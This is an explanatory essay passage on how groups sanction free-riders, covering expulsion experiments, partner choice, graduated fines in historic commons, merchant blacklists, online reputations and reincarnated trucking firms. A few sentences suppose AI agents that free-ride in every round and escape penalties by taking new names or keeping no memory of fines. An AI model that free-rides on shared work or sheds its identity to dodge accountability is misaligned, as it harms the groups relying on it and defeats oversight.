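The middle column applies to a good that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as a shared database. The others lose nothing by expelling a permanent free-rider, but they also gain nothing directly. If they expel someone who erred once and would otherwise have contributed, each remaining member loses 8 tokens a round and the expelled player loses 12, for a total loss of 36 tokens a round among the four of them. The right-hand column applies to a good that members divide up, such as computing time. A free-rider uses up what the others could have had, so they gain by removing him.

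Members may overlook this cost because they are not charged for it directly. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, expelled players had usually contributed something, on average just over 6 dollars in the period that led to their expulsion. If they had stayed and kept contributing that much, each remaining member would have received about 1.20 dollars more in every later period. That is nearly five times the fee for voting, which members paid only once.

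A second expulsion from a group of four can do even more damage. Each member receives 0.4 tokens for every token contributed, so if the two remaining members both contribute their 20 tokens, they earn 16 each, less than if they had kept them. At this rate of return, cooperation benefits the group only if it has at least three members, as Solda and Villeval (2020) point out in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*.

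The rest of the group loses less by expelling a member if they can replace him at once. Suppose that newcomers contribute in 75% of rounds and that the member who erred would contribute in 90% of future rounds. Keeping him gives each of the others an average of 31.2 tokens a round, expelling him without a replacement gives them 24, and replacing him gives them 30. A replacement reduces the loss to each of them from 7.2 tokens a round to 1.2. If newcomers were more reliable than he was, the others would gain by replacing him. Groups with a queue of applicants can therefore be strict, even about a first mistake, and lose little. But if other groups also need members, the expelled player may quickly find a new place, and the threat of expulsion is then a much weaker deterrent.

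If a group expels an AI agent and replaces it with another instance of the same agent, the new instance is likely to contribute about as often as the old one did, so the group gains nothing.

Exclusion can protect a group even from a party that feels no loss. Suppose one of the four players dividing a pot is an AI agent that free-rides in every round, whatever happens to its earnings. Fining it 12 tokens a round leaves the other three with 24 tokens each, minus whatever the fine costs them. Excluding it raises their earnings to 32 tokens each. The agent would free-ride again if it were readmitted, so the protection lasts only as long as it stays out.

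Expulsion protects contributors less directly when the good is not divided up. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do, and one visible free-rider can lead them to stop. If the other three players stop contributing, each one's earnings fall from 24 tokens to 20. Expelling the free-rider may prevent this, even though removing him adds nothing to the pot.

### Refusing to deal with someone

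When people deal with one another in pairs, they can drop a partner without a vote. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, tested what happens when players can choose their partners. According to Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), they recruited nearly 800 people online and put them in networks of 20 to 30. In each round, a player could either pay to give points to everyone he was linked to or do nothing. He could not give to some neighbours and not others, so the only way to stop giving to a free-rider while still giving to cooperators was to cut the link. After each round, randomly chosen players could change some of their links.

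Cooperation stayed high when players could change their links often, but broke down when the links were fixed or players could change them only occasionally. Players cut links to people who had given nothing and formed new ones with people who had been generous. Players who began by giving nothing were twice as likely to become cooperative after others had shunned them.

People may cooperate to gain new partners as well as to avoid losing current ones. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues found that players in networks with changing links were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. The researchers suggest that these players wanted to attract new partners, which could make cooperation worthwhile even for someone whose current partners were all selfish.

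More freedom to change partners does not always increase cooperation. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, which covers 1,529 participants in 90 networks, reports that cooperation was highest when ties changed at an intermediate rate. Cooperation can also last when ties are fixed. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* describes experiments in which cooperation stayed high in fixed networks and was higher than in populations where anyone could meet anyone.

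Refusing to work with someone has some practical advantages over expelling him. One person can act on what he knows without persuading half the group, and if he is wrong, the person he refuses loses one partner rather than all of them. But a free-rider can go on exploiting everyone who has not yet heard about him, unless members share a list of people to avoid.

### Moving between groups that can refuse entry

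Cooperators might be able to leave free-riders instead of expelling them, but free-riders have every reason to follow. Cinyabuguma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ehrhart and Keser in which players could join any group. Cooperators had no protection from free-riders who followed them, and little cooperation survived. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people could move around a grid while playing a social dilemma with whoever was nearby. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, because those at the edges grew tired of being cheated. Being able to move had no noticeable overall effect on cooperation.

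Page, Putterman and Unel (2005), in *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, gave players a say in who joined them. Sixteen students at a time played 20 rounds in groups of four. After every third round, they saw one another's average contributions and could pay a small fee to rank the other 15 as future partners. A computer then tended to put together people who had ranked one another highly. Other students stayed in fixed groups, could pay 25 cents to reduce someone's earnings by a dollar, or had both ranking and punishment. (All amounts are in experimental dollars.)

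| Arrangement | Average contribution, out of 10 | Average earnings, out of a possible 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups with punishment | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| Regrouping | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| Regrouping with punishment | 8.1 | 13.8 |

Regrouping and punishment raised contributions by almost the same amount, but players earned more with regrouping because punishment destroys earnings. Adding punishment to regrouping raised contributions further but slightly lowered earnings.

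The groups that formed first contributed the most, and those that formed last the least. Sorting alone would not change the total, so people must also have contributed more. Page and colleagues concluded that most of the students were conditional cooperators, who could more safely contribute among others like themselves. A minority cared only about money, but even they had a reason to contribute if it got them into a better group.

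Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, used a simulation to separate the effect of letting players choose whether to join a group from the effect of letting groups refuse them. They divided 100 simulated players at random into groups of about five. Each player either always contributed or never did, and had a public score that rose with each contribution and fell with each failure to contribute. Group members shared what they produced, and players who stayed out or were refused entry earned nothing. Each generation lasted ten rounds, after which players copied the traits of others and were most likely to copy high earners. The simulation began with a population of free-riders and ran for 10,000 generations.

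When players could choose whether to join a group but no group could turn them away, contributing never became established, because free-riders joined the cooperative groups too. Contributing spread when groups could refuse applicants and every member had to approve a newcomer. It did not spread when one member's approval was enough, because lenient members let free-riders in.

Free-riding declined in the simulation even though the players could not fear exclusion, because those refused entry earned little, so others seldom copied them. Free-riding could decline in the same way among AI agents if operators copied the highest-earning configurations, even if no agent ever changed its behaviour in response to exclusion. In the simulation, however, everyone knew everyone else's score, and nobody could get rid of a bad score before the next generation.

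Groups usually have to rely on what others tell them. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, had 216 people play three versions of a public goods game, each for six rounds. Players had 10 points per round and joined a new group of four each round, so nobody met the same person twice within a game. In the basic version, they knew nothing about their new partners. In the second, they could send a note about one current partner to the people that partner would meet next. In the third, the notes' recipients could also vote to exclude one person from the coming round, and two votes were enough to exclude someone.

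| Version | Average contribution in the first round, out of 10 | Average total over six rounds, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 17.5 |
| Notes | 6.0 | 29.8 |
| Notes and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 |

Players took more than 80% of their opportunities to send a note, and wrote most often about people who had contributed less than their group's average. Contributions rose from round to round only in the version with exclusion. In that version, players missed 15% of their rounds because their groups left them out. Feinberg and colleagues counted those rounds as contributions of zero, so the average among people who were allowed to play was higher, at about 84% of their points. When a group left someone out, the experimenters lowered the pot's multiplier from 2 to 1.5, which kept the return to each member at half a point per point contributed. Groups did much better with exclusion, even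 though they lost a possible contributor each time they used it.

### Letting people back in

In that experiment, players who had sat out a round later contributed about as much as those who had not. It is hard to tell from real life whether a longer exclusion would have improved their behavior more. Studies of prison sentences, for instance, have found conflicting effects of sentence length, partly because people with long sentences differ in other ways from people with short ones.

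Solda and Villeval tested exclusion with 208 people in Lyon, who played 20 periods in groups of four. Each period, a common account started with 20 units per member, and each player decided how much to take, up to 20 units. Every unit left in the account paid 0.4 to each member, so the incentives were the same as in the standard game, where players contribute to the account. Any two members could exclude a third, who then received 10 units a period while excluded. Some groups could exclude people for one period, others for three, and a third set chose between one, two and three periods.

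| Length of exclusion | Average amount left by each active player, out of 20 | Average earnings of all players | Average earnings of players not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 3.1 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| One period | 9.9 | 21.6 | 24.8 |
| Three periods | 15.0 | 22.6 | 26.2 |
| Chosen by the group | 12.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |

The first column of figures covers only periods with at least three active members, since smaller groups had nothing to gain from cooperating. The difference between one and three periods of exclusion fits the payoffs. An excluded player loses 22 units a period if the group is fully cooperating, so the expected loss from one period of exclusion exceeds the 12-unit gain from taking everything only if the chance of exclusion is above 55%. With three periods, 18% is enough. Yet average earnings barely differed between the four arrangements. Members who stayed in benefited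 from the extra cooperation, but excluded players earned little and left their groups with fewer active members.

When the experimenters set the length of an exclusion, people returning after three periods took about 4 units less than people returning after one, controlling for how much they had taken before. When the group chose the length, people excluded for two or three periods took about 3 units more on their return than those excluded for one.

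Returning players could also take revenge by voting to exclude every other active member. Where the length of exclusion was fixed, 43% did so after one period and 27% after three, though the gap disappeared once Solda and Villeval allowed for other differences. Where the group chose the length, 8% did so after one period, 50% after two and 46% after three. Solda and Villeval think people respond to what the choice reveals about the others' intentions. One period seems lenient when the group could have imposed three, and three seems harsh when it could have imposed one. But groups gave longer exclusions to worse offenders, who may have been more inclined to retaliate anyway. An AI agent that kept no memory of its exclusion would have no reason to improve or to take revenge.

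Exclusion may also fail to correct someone who wanted to avoid taking part. Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, simulated a group of agents that had to defeat increasingly strong enemies. An agent could hide during a battle and leave the risk to others, and the only penalty was to lose access to the weapons and medicine that the group captured. An agent that did not intend to fight lost little by this, and the group was left with fewer well-armed fighters. Groups survived best when exclusion began short and grew longer with each repeated offence. Exclusions of a fixed length could be too weak to change an agent's behaviour or so long that they weakened the whole group.

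## Graduated penalties and appointed enforcers in real communities

A graduated sanction is a penalty that starts small and rises if the offender repeats the offence, like the exclusions that grew longer each time in Blackledge and colleagues' simulation. Villages that share water, pasture or forest have punished offenders this way for centuries, usually with fines. Many also appoint someone to catch offenders and collect the fines, so that members do not have to punish one another.

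### Why the first penalty is small

A single offence is weak evidence that someone is a cheat, because careful people make mistakes too. Suppose 90% of a group's members are careful and break a rule by accident in 5% of rounds, while the other 10% are cheats who break it in half of all rounds.

| Offences in consecutive rounds | Chance that the offender is a cheat | Chance that the offender is careful |
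|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 47% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 99% | 1% |

A group that expelled every first offender would lose a careful member almost half the time. If it waited for a third offence in a row, it would hardly ever make that mistake, though each cheat would do more damage before leaving.

Ostrom (1990) gives further reasons for graduated penalties in *Governing the Commons*, a study of communities that have managed shared resources for generations. Most members keep the rules as long as they believe others do too. Someone who breaks a rule in an emergency may resent a heavy fine and become less willing to comply in future. A small fine avoids this and still reminds him that people are watching. Being caught also reassures him that his neighbours would probably catch anyone else who broke the rule. If he keeps offending, they need a heavier penalty to stop him and discourage others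 from copying him.

Small early fines can leave the first offences profitable. In the four-player game, free-riding gains a player 12 tokens. If the group always catches him and fines him 2 tokens for a first offence, 10 for a second and 40 for a third, a player who cares only about money will free-ride twice, gain 24 tokens, pay 12 in fines and then stop. A flat fine of 13 tokens would deter him from the start, but a careful member would also pay 13 tokens for every accident. A rising scale therefore suits groups in which most offences are accidents or emergencies, or in which members have more to lose than the fine.

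### Water thieves and forest detectives

Farmers near the Spanish city of Valencia have shared irrigation canals for at least 550 years. In 1435, 84 of them met in a monastery to approve written rules, including fines for breaking them. When water is low, farmers along a canal take turns, and each may take as much as he needs if he wastes none. The next farmer therefore has to wait nearby, where he can easily watch the one before him. The farmers on each canal elect an official, the syndic, who must farm land there himself and who employs guards to patrol it. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals hold a court outside the cathedral, and the syndic whose canal is in dispute does not judge the case.

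Surviving books of fines from a similar system at Castellón list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest, and 42% of the offences involved taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had around 25 opportunities a year to steal water. The books record about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8% of those opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers would have stolen water at only about 3% of their opportunities.

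The rules allowed heavy fines, but officials charged a few pennies at most. That cannot have been enough to deter a farmer who cared only about money, since stolen water could save a season's crop. He also risked humiliation in front of neighbours he would deal with for the rest of his life. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appear in that year's book only once. A few kept offending, and one quarrelsome farmer faced 13 accusations of theft in 1486 and made five accusations himself. The books show that theft could be rare even when fines were tiny. They are weaker evidence that fines rose with repeated offences, because Ostrom does not report such a rise, and the fines also varied with the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means.

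Ostrom draws on Margaret McKean's study of three Japanese villages that shared forests and mountain meadows. Most villages hired "detectives", who patrolled on horseback in pairs. For an occasional offence, a detective might demand some cash or sake for himself. The village also confiscated whatever the offender had cut, and held his tools and horse until he paid a fine. Written codes set penalties that increased with the offender's record, and fines ranged from very low to extremely high. Villagers occasionally shunned a serious offender completely, and as a last resort they could banish him.

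The detectives could also use their own judgement. One of them found 30 people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles in a forest that was still closed. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late. Their fine was a donation to the village school.

### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom used these and other cases to derive eight design principles, conditions that help explain why some communities managed a shared resource successfully for so long. She called the list speculative. It came mainly from successful communities, and unsuccessful ones might have met the same conditions.

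*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 77 later cases, including failures, and split three principles in two. In the table, a case fits a principle if a successful community met the condition or an unsuccessful one did not. The totals differ because many case studies did not cover every principle.

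| Design principle | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 29 | 13 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| Members' benefits are in proportion to what they put in | 20 | 2 |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 36 | 13 |
| Someone monitors the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
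| Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| Sanctions are graduated | 25 | 11 |
| Disputes can be settled quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| Governments accept the users' right to organise | 35 | 16 |
| Larger systems have several layers of organisation | 34 | 17 |

Of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions, 13 succeeded, compared with 4 of the 16 without them. Of the 28 communities whose monitors were users or answered to users, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 without such monitors. The second difference is much larger, so who enforces the rules may matter more than whether penalties are graduated.

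These comparisons cannot show what caused success. A community that already works well may find it easier to agree on fair penalties and supervise its guards. The comparisons also don't show that rising penalties work better than fixed ones, since communities without graduated sanctions may have had fixed penalties or none. Having graduated penalties in the rules is not enough either. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had them, but only one applied them strictly, and only that one managed its forest successfully.

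The review also found a few researchers who doubt that a close-knit community needs sanctions. One of them, Cleaver, studied villages in Zimbabwe where people shared water and preferred to take time to reach agreement rather than set and impose penalties. FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* therefore exaggerates in reporting unanimous agreement that effective sanctions are a major factor in success.

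Fishing communities often manage their fisheries by deciding who may fish and where. Pinkerton and Weinstein, whom Cox and colleagues cite, found that villagers with inshore fisheries controlled fishing mainly by keeping outsiders away. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers take turns at the fishing sites. Anyone who fishes at the wrong site is likely to meet the person whose turn it is, so the community needs almost no separate monitoring.

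### Do people punish like this outside the laboratory?

In all these communities, enforcement was at least partly organised, whereas in most punishment experiments individuals decide for themselves whether to pay to punish a free-rider. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that such experiments reveal something real about human motives. But he finds no good evidence that small societies rely on individuals punishing at a net loss to themselves to sustain economic cooperation.

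Offenders may retaliate against people who punish them. Most experimenters design their studies to prevent this. In the few experiments that allowed it, players avenged about a quarter of the punishments, and punishment no longer increased cooperation. Outside the laboratory, people can usually choose an easier or safer response, such as gossip, ridicule or moving away. The Hadza, foragers in East Africa, most often say that they deal with a lazy or stingy person by leaving him behind.

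Guala retells an episode from Colin Turnbull's study of Mbuti hunters in central Congo, who catch animals by setting their nets in a long arc. A hunter named Cephu secretly moved his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal that came. The others mocked him, and one of their leaders suggested that he leave if he thought himself too important for them. Cephu's own group was too small to hunt alone, so he apologised, and the others took all his meat. Later that evening one of them brought his family some food. In most experiments the money a free-rider loses goes to no one, but the Mbuti ate the meat they took, and they lost almost nothing by punishing him.

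Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd and colleagues, replying to Guala, argue that his standard for how much punishers must lose is too strict. They count any net loss, however small. They also cite severe losses among the Aranda of central Australia, where elders sometimes chose young men to execute a wrongdoer. In two cases, the wrongdoer's relatives killed the young men in return. Simon Gächter argues that observers seldom see punishment partly because a credible threat makes it unnecessary, as in his 50-round experiment. Guala answers that this could explain why evidence is missing but cannot replace it. He adds that nobody had properly measured what punishers outside the laboratory lose and gain.

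#### Evidence from foragers, herders and voters

Wiessner's *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* uses records of 308 conversations among foragers in southern Africa. By Guala's count, they include 171 episodes of punishment, most of it purely verbal. About 8% had bad consequences for the punishers, such as broken friendships or the loss of a group member, and only 2% led to physical confrontation. In her reply to Guala, Wiessner counts six cases out of 124, or about 5%, in which punishment was a burden to the punishers. These cases concerned land, sexual behaviour and the removal of an ageing leader, and more than five people shared the burden each time. On either count, the records offer little support for the idea that individuals take on heavy personal burdens to discipline free-riders.

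The Ju/'hoansi do not admire people who often punish harshly, and call them "biting things". Criticism seems to work better when several people join in. The anthropologists von Rueden and Gurven note that punishment by a coalition was twice as likely to make the accused conform. But Singh and Garfield (2022) note that gossip and other verbal sanctions seemed to have only limited effect among the Ju/'hoansi. According to a summary by Peaceful Societies, Wiessner concluded that rapid social change and alcohol had weakened these methods so much that government-backed councils might have to replace them.

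The Turkana, herders in East Africa with no central authority, provide better evidence for Guala's critics. Mathew and Boyd (2011) found that punishment of cowardice and other free-riding plays an important part in Turkana warfare. The community decides whether a warrior has broken a norm, and men of his age group then beat him. These men are not the people he harmed, and punishing him takes time and may damage friendships. Guala objects that the study did not measure how much the punishers lose, and that they lose less by acting together. Singh and Garfield add that findings about war may not apply to most offences within a group. In their own study of the Mentawai, an Indonesian people, formal penalties did more to restore cooperation between two parties than to enforce norms.

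There was even less evidence about strangers when Guala wrote. He knew of no natural field experiment on costly punishment, one in which people go about their ordinary lives, ideally unaware that they are being studied. One of his critics pointed to an American experiment in which Gerber and colleagues threatened to reveal to neighbours whether a person had voted. Turnout rose by about eight percentage points. Guala replied that the result shows how much people care about their reputations, but not whether anyone would give something up to expose a non-voter.

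### Appointing someone to punish

By the end of this exchange, the two sides agreed that people in small societies usually carry out severe punishment together. A group that appoints an enforcer goes further by sharing the cost in advance. If every member has to pay, nobody can save money by leaving the punishing to others.

Suppose the four players hire a guard for 4 tokens a round. If everyone contributes, each earns 31 tokens instead of 32, still far more than the 20 they would earn without cooperation. The guard costs as much per round as the other three players would together spend to cancel one free-rider's gain. But the players have to pay the guard even when nobody offends, while peer punishment costs them tokens only when they carry it out. Hiring a guard therefore makes more sense when offences are common or punishers fear retaliation.

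Many communities have used fines to help pay for enforcement. In Törbel, a Swiss village, the official who checked that nobody sent too many cows to the shared pasture kept half of each fine. At Castellón, the accuser received a third and the syndic the rest. Guala describes Marco Casari's study of more than 200 villages in the Trentino region of northern Italy, which adopted written charters between 1200 and 1800 to protect their common pastures. Guards there also kept a third of the fines. They collected most fines from trespassers rather than villagers, either because villagers rarely broke the rules or because their neighbours preferred to reproach them and gossip about them when they did.

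A guard who keeps part of each fine has a reason to look for offenders, but also to invent them. In Valencia, a farmer who thinks a guard has treated him unfairly can complain to the Thursday court in front of his neighbours, and a syndic who allocates water unfairly can lose his post. A guard on a fixed wage has less reason to invent offences but may not bother to look for real ones. Cox and colleagues compare two forests in Nepal. In one, local households paid two guards and supervised their work. In the other, the authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much timber. Two forests are too few to show that supervising guards protects a forest, but the results fit the much larger difference that accountable monitors made across the review.

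Simply having guards is a less reliable sign of success. A study in the Indian Himalayas found that forests were in better condition where villages had hired guards for more months. Another study of 95 community forests in India found the opposite, and suggests that villages hired guards because their forests were already in poor condition.

People also seem to accept penalties more readily when they have a say in them. In the common-pool experiments, the groups that voted for fines rarely broke their agreements. Guala cites experiments by Yamagishi and by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) in which players preferred groups that could impose sanctions and tended to move to them. In another, by Casari and Luini, players cooperated more when punishment needed the support of several people, and there were fewer attempts at revenge and fewer attacks on cooperators. Guala suggests that rules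 imposed from outside often fail because people do not regard them as legitimate. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, also cites large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world that challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than the people who use them.

### What a rising scale requires

A group can punish repeat offenders more heavily only if it can recognize them. In Valencia, the right to water belongs to the land, so a farmer cannot escape his record by changing his name. The Japanese villages registered households and required permission for a household to split in two, which also made it hard for an offender to start again with a clean record.

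The operator of an AI agent may be able to give it a new name in minutes. With fines of 2, 10 and 40 tokens, a player who takes a new name after every offence pays only 2 tokens each time. Over ten rounds of free-riding he gains 100 tokens after fines, while a player who has to keep his name gains 12 from two offences and then stops. The flat fine of 13 tokens would deter both, if the group could collect it before the offender disappeared. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* stresses the institutions that make sanctions among AI agents proportional and reversible. A group cannot make a penalty proportional to an agent's past offences, or lift it later, if it can't identify the agent.

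Graduated penalties also work only if earlier penalties affect the offender's later behaviour. In the Japanese villages, someone who had already paid a fine could expect a heavier penalty next time, and so had more reason to stop. If an AI agent keeps no memory between tasks and its operator ignores the fines, raising them won't change what the agent does. Starting with small penalties then only gives it more time to do harm before the group excludes it.

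## Blacklists, and those who return under new names

A trader who cheats a partner usually loses that partner's business. If the victim can warn others, the trader may lose theirs too. A blacklist passes such warnings on. It can be a written register, a row of photographs on a wall, or what merchants tell one another in letters.

Suppose a seller makes 50 dollars a year from each of 20 buyers and can cheat one of them out of 300 dollars. If only the victim stops buying, the seller takes six years to lose as much as he gained. If all 20 stop, he takes less than four months. For this to work, the buyers have to recognise him when he next offers them something, what they have heard about him has to be true, and they have to turn him away even when he offers a good price. If half of them deal with him anyway, he loses only 500 dollars a year instead of 1,000.

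### Merchants who boycotted cheats

The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean. They sent goods to agents overseas who could easily have kept the proceeds. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif uses their surviving letters to argue that they hired agents only from their own community, and that if an agent cheated one of them, none would employ him until he paid compensation. Around 1055, merchants heard that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he had compensated the victim.

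According to Greif, a merchant in Sicily who had lost nothing would still give up a useful agent who had cheated someone else, because a known cheat is more expensive to keep honest. Suppose an agent is holding goods worth 100 dinars and expects to earn 30 dinars from each of five merchants over the coming years. If he steals the goods, he loses 150 dinars of future income. But if four of the merchants already refuse to employ him, he has only 30 dinars to lose, so he gains by stealing. The fifth merchant would have to offer him more than 100 dinars to keep him honest, over three times what an agent in good standing would accept. Each merchant therefore has a selfish reason to join the boycott, as long as he expects the others to join it too. The argument is weaker when nobody has to trust the cheat with anything, since a merchant whom he pays in advance takes no risk by dealing with him.

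Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this history in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2012). They found no good evidence of a closed coalition that punished cheats collectively, and argued that the traders also used courts and did business with outsiders. Greif replied the same year, in *The Maghribi traders: a reappraisal?*, that the documents show legal action playing only a marginal part in dealings with overseas agents. The surviving disputes are too few to settle how much the traders relied on boycotts, and when the threat of a boycott kept an agent honest, there was no dispute to record. The letters do show that an accusation could lose an agent business at the other end of the Mediterranean, but it is less clear that this would have been enough to keep agents honest without courts.

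Letters work less well when traders are too numerous to know one another. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how a private judge could keep the record for them. They had in mind the law merchant, the commercial custom that merchants' courts applied at medieval fairs such as those in Champagne. In the model, a trader can pay the judge a small fee to find out whether a new partner has an unpaid judgment against him. If the partner then cheats, the trader can complain and the judge can award damages. If the cheat does not pay, the judge can record this but cannot force him to pay.

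Suppose cheating brings in 10 coins, the damages are 15, and a clean record is worth 50 coins in future trade. A trader who has cheated will pay the 15 to protect the 50, so he would have done better not to cheat. In the model, traders also have a reason to consult the record, because only those who paid for a check may complain later. They have a reason to act on what they learn, since a trader with an unpaid judgment has no good name left to protect and will probably cheat again. This explains how such a system could work without a state, but is not evidence that the fairs worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that public authorities did much of the enforcing in Champagne.

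Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes a similar system among diamond dealers in modern New York. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of the courts. If the loser paid, the club kept the case secret. If he did not, it posted his picture in the clubroom with a notice of what he had done, and informed diamond exchanges in other countries, whose members could then avoid him too.

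Both the judge's record and the club's notice concern unpaid awards, so an offender can avoid being listed by compensating his victim. Both also work only if he can't return under a new name. Dealers knew one another's faces and often one another's families, and the club vetted applicants, so a stranger with no history would have found it hard to get in.

### How often people need to know a record

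Hu and colleagues cite a condition from Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (2005) for when reputation can sustain cooperation. Let *c* be what it costs to help someone, *b* what the help is worth to the person who gets it, and *q* the chance that a potential helper knows that person's reputation. Cooperation can last if

*q* > *c*/*b*.

The condition follows from comparing an honest party with a cheat. Suppose everyone else helps anyone they don't know to be a cheat. An honest party earns *b* − *c* from helping once and being helped once. A cheat never helps, so he does not lose *c*, but only those who don't know about him help him, so he earns (1 − *q*) × *b* on average. The honest party does better when *b* − *c* is larger than (1 − *q*) × *b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

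If helping costs 4 tokens and is worth 10, the threshold is 0.4.

| Chance that a helper knows the record | An honest party earns | A cheat earns |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 8 |
| 40% | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 2 |

This simple version assumes that records are accurate, that people always refuse known cheats, and that people who do so don't damage their own reputations. It also assumes that cheats keep their names. Suppose that people look up a partner's record in 60% of dealings, but half the time a cheat is using a new name with no record. The chance that they know about him falls to 30%, and cheating is again the better strategy. They would have to look up more than 80% of partners to make honesty the better strategy. If cheats used new names 60% of the time or more, even looking up every partner would not be enough.

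Ratings on online marketplaces greatly increase *q*, because anyone can read them before buying. In *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick and colleagues studied an established seller of vintage postcards who offered matched lots under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more for the lots under his usual name. At that rate, a seller who took in 10,000 dollars a month under an established name would take in about 9,250 under a new one, if he sold the same amount. A fraud worth 5,000 dollars would leave him better off unless he needed about seven months or more to rebuild his reputation. The 8% figure comes from one seller and one kind of product, and a new seller might also find fewer buyers.

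In a smaller test with the same postcards, one or two negative ratings did not change what buyers would pay a new seller. An established seller has more to lose. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that an eBay seller's sales grew by about 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8% a week after it. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and received more negative ratings than usual just before they did. Complaints may have discouraged some of them, while others may have already decided to leave and stopped trying to serve their customers well. Cabral and Hortaçsu could see when an account went quiet, but not whether its owner had stopped selling.

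Buyers who check every seller's rating may also learn little about which sellers cheat if nearly all the ratings are good. Hu and colleagues note that nearly all listings on Airbnb, the home-rental site, have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and that much of the rise in online ratings reflects laxer standards rather than better service.

### Trucking firms that come back

American trucking and bus companies need a registration number from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), and their safety record is attached to it. Some companies that the government has shut down apply for another number under a new name. People in the industry call them chameleon carriers, and the legal term is reincarnated carriers. FMCSA's *Amendment to Agency Rules of Practice* (2012) explains that carriers have also done this to avoid fines or get around a refused application, and that some have moved their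 drivers, vehicles and customers to a second company they already controlled.

A fatal bus crash in Sherman, Texas, in 2008 made the danger obvious. Investigators found that the bus company was a new version of one that the agency had recently shut down, and that its application for permission to operate was still pending. The agency then began checking new bus and household-moving companies for links to earlier ones. But *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, notes that these companies made up only 2% of new applicants in 2010, and nearly all the rest carried freight.

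GAO could not count chameleon carriers directly, because proving each case takes an investigation and sometimes a legal process. Instead, it searched the register for new applicants whose details matched those of an earlier carrier with a motive to hide, such as a history of safety violations. It found 759 such applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. According to FreightWaves' *Data helping insurers, government crack down on chameleon trucking companies*, the agency received 65,631 applications in 2010, so about 1.7% of applicants were suspects.

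Severe crashes involved 18% of the suspected chameleons, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA urged to step up effort against reincarnated carriers* reports GAO's count of 217 deaths and 3,561 injuries from 2005 to 2010 in crashes involving these carriers. The carriers were not necessarily to blame for every crash, and some crashes would have happened whichever company had been on the road. Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers’ true colors* (2026) cites a more recent industry figure that chameleon carriers have four times the usual risk of a severe crash.

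The old record was evidently still a useful warning about the new company, but it would have been a poor reason to reject every suspect. If the 18% rate applied to the 1,136 suspects of 2010, about 200 had a severe crash and more than 900 did not. Some of those 900 may have been honest firms that had bought a failed company's trucks or moved into its premises. The search would also have missed any chameleon that shared no details with its predecessor, so 1.7% could be too high or too low.

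#### What the regulator can do

Since 2012, the agency has been able to close a reincarnated carrier or merge its record with the old company's. According to FMCSA's *Operations out of service and record consolidation proceedings (reincarnated carriers)* (2024), the current test is whether there is "substantial continuity" between the two companies. The agency can consider 13 factors, including shared owners, managers, drivers, vehicles, addresses, insurance and customers, as well as whether someone created the new company to escape the old one's record. It can also consider what the new company paid for the old one's assets, which helps distinguish a real sale from a change of name.

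Merging the records is the milder remedy. The company can keep operating, but its history is now visible under its new number. An order normally takes effect after 21 days. If the company contests it within 15 days, the order is suspended until the agency decides, unless the agency lifts the suspension. This delay protects honest companies that were matched by mistake, but it also lets dishonest ones operate for longer.

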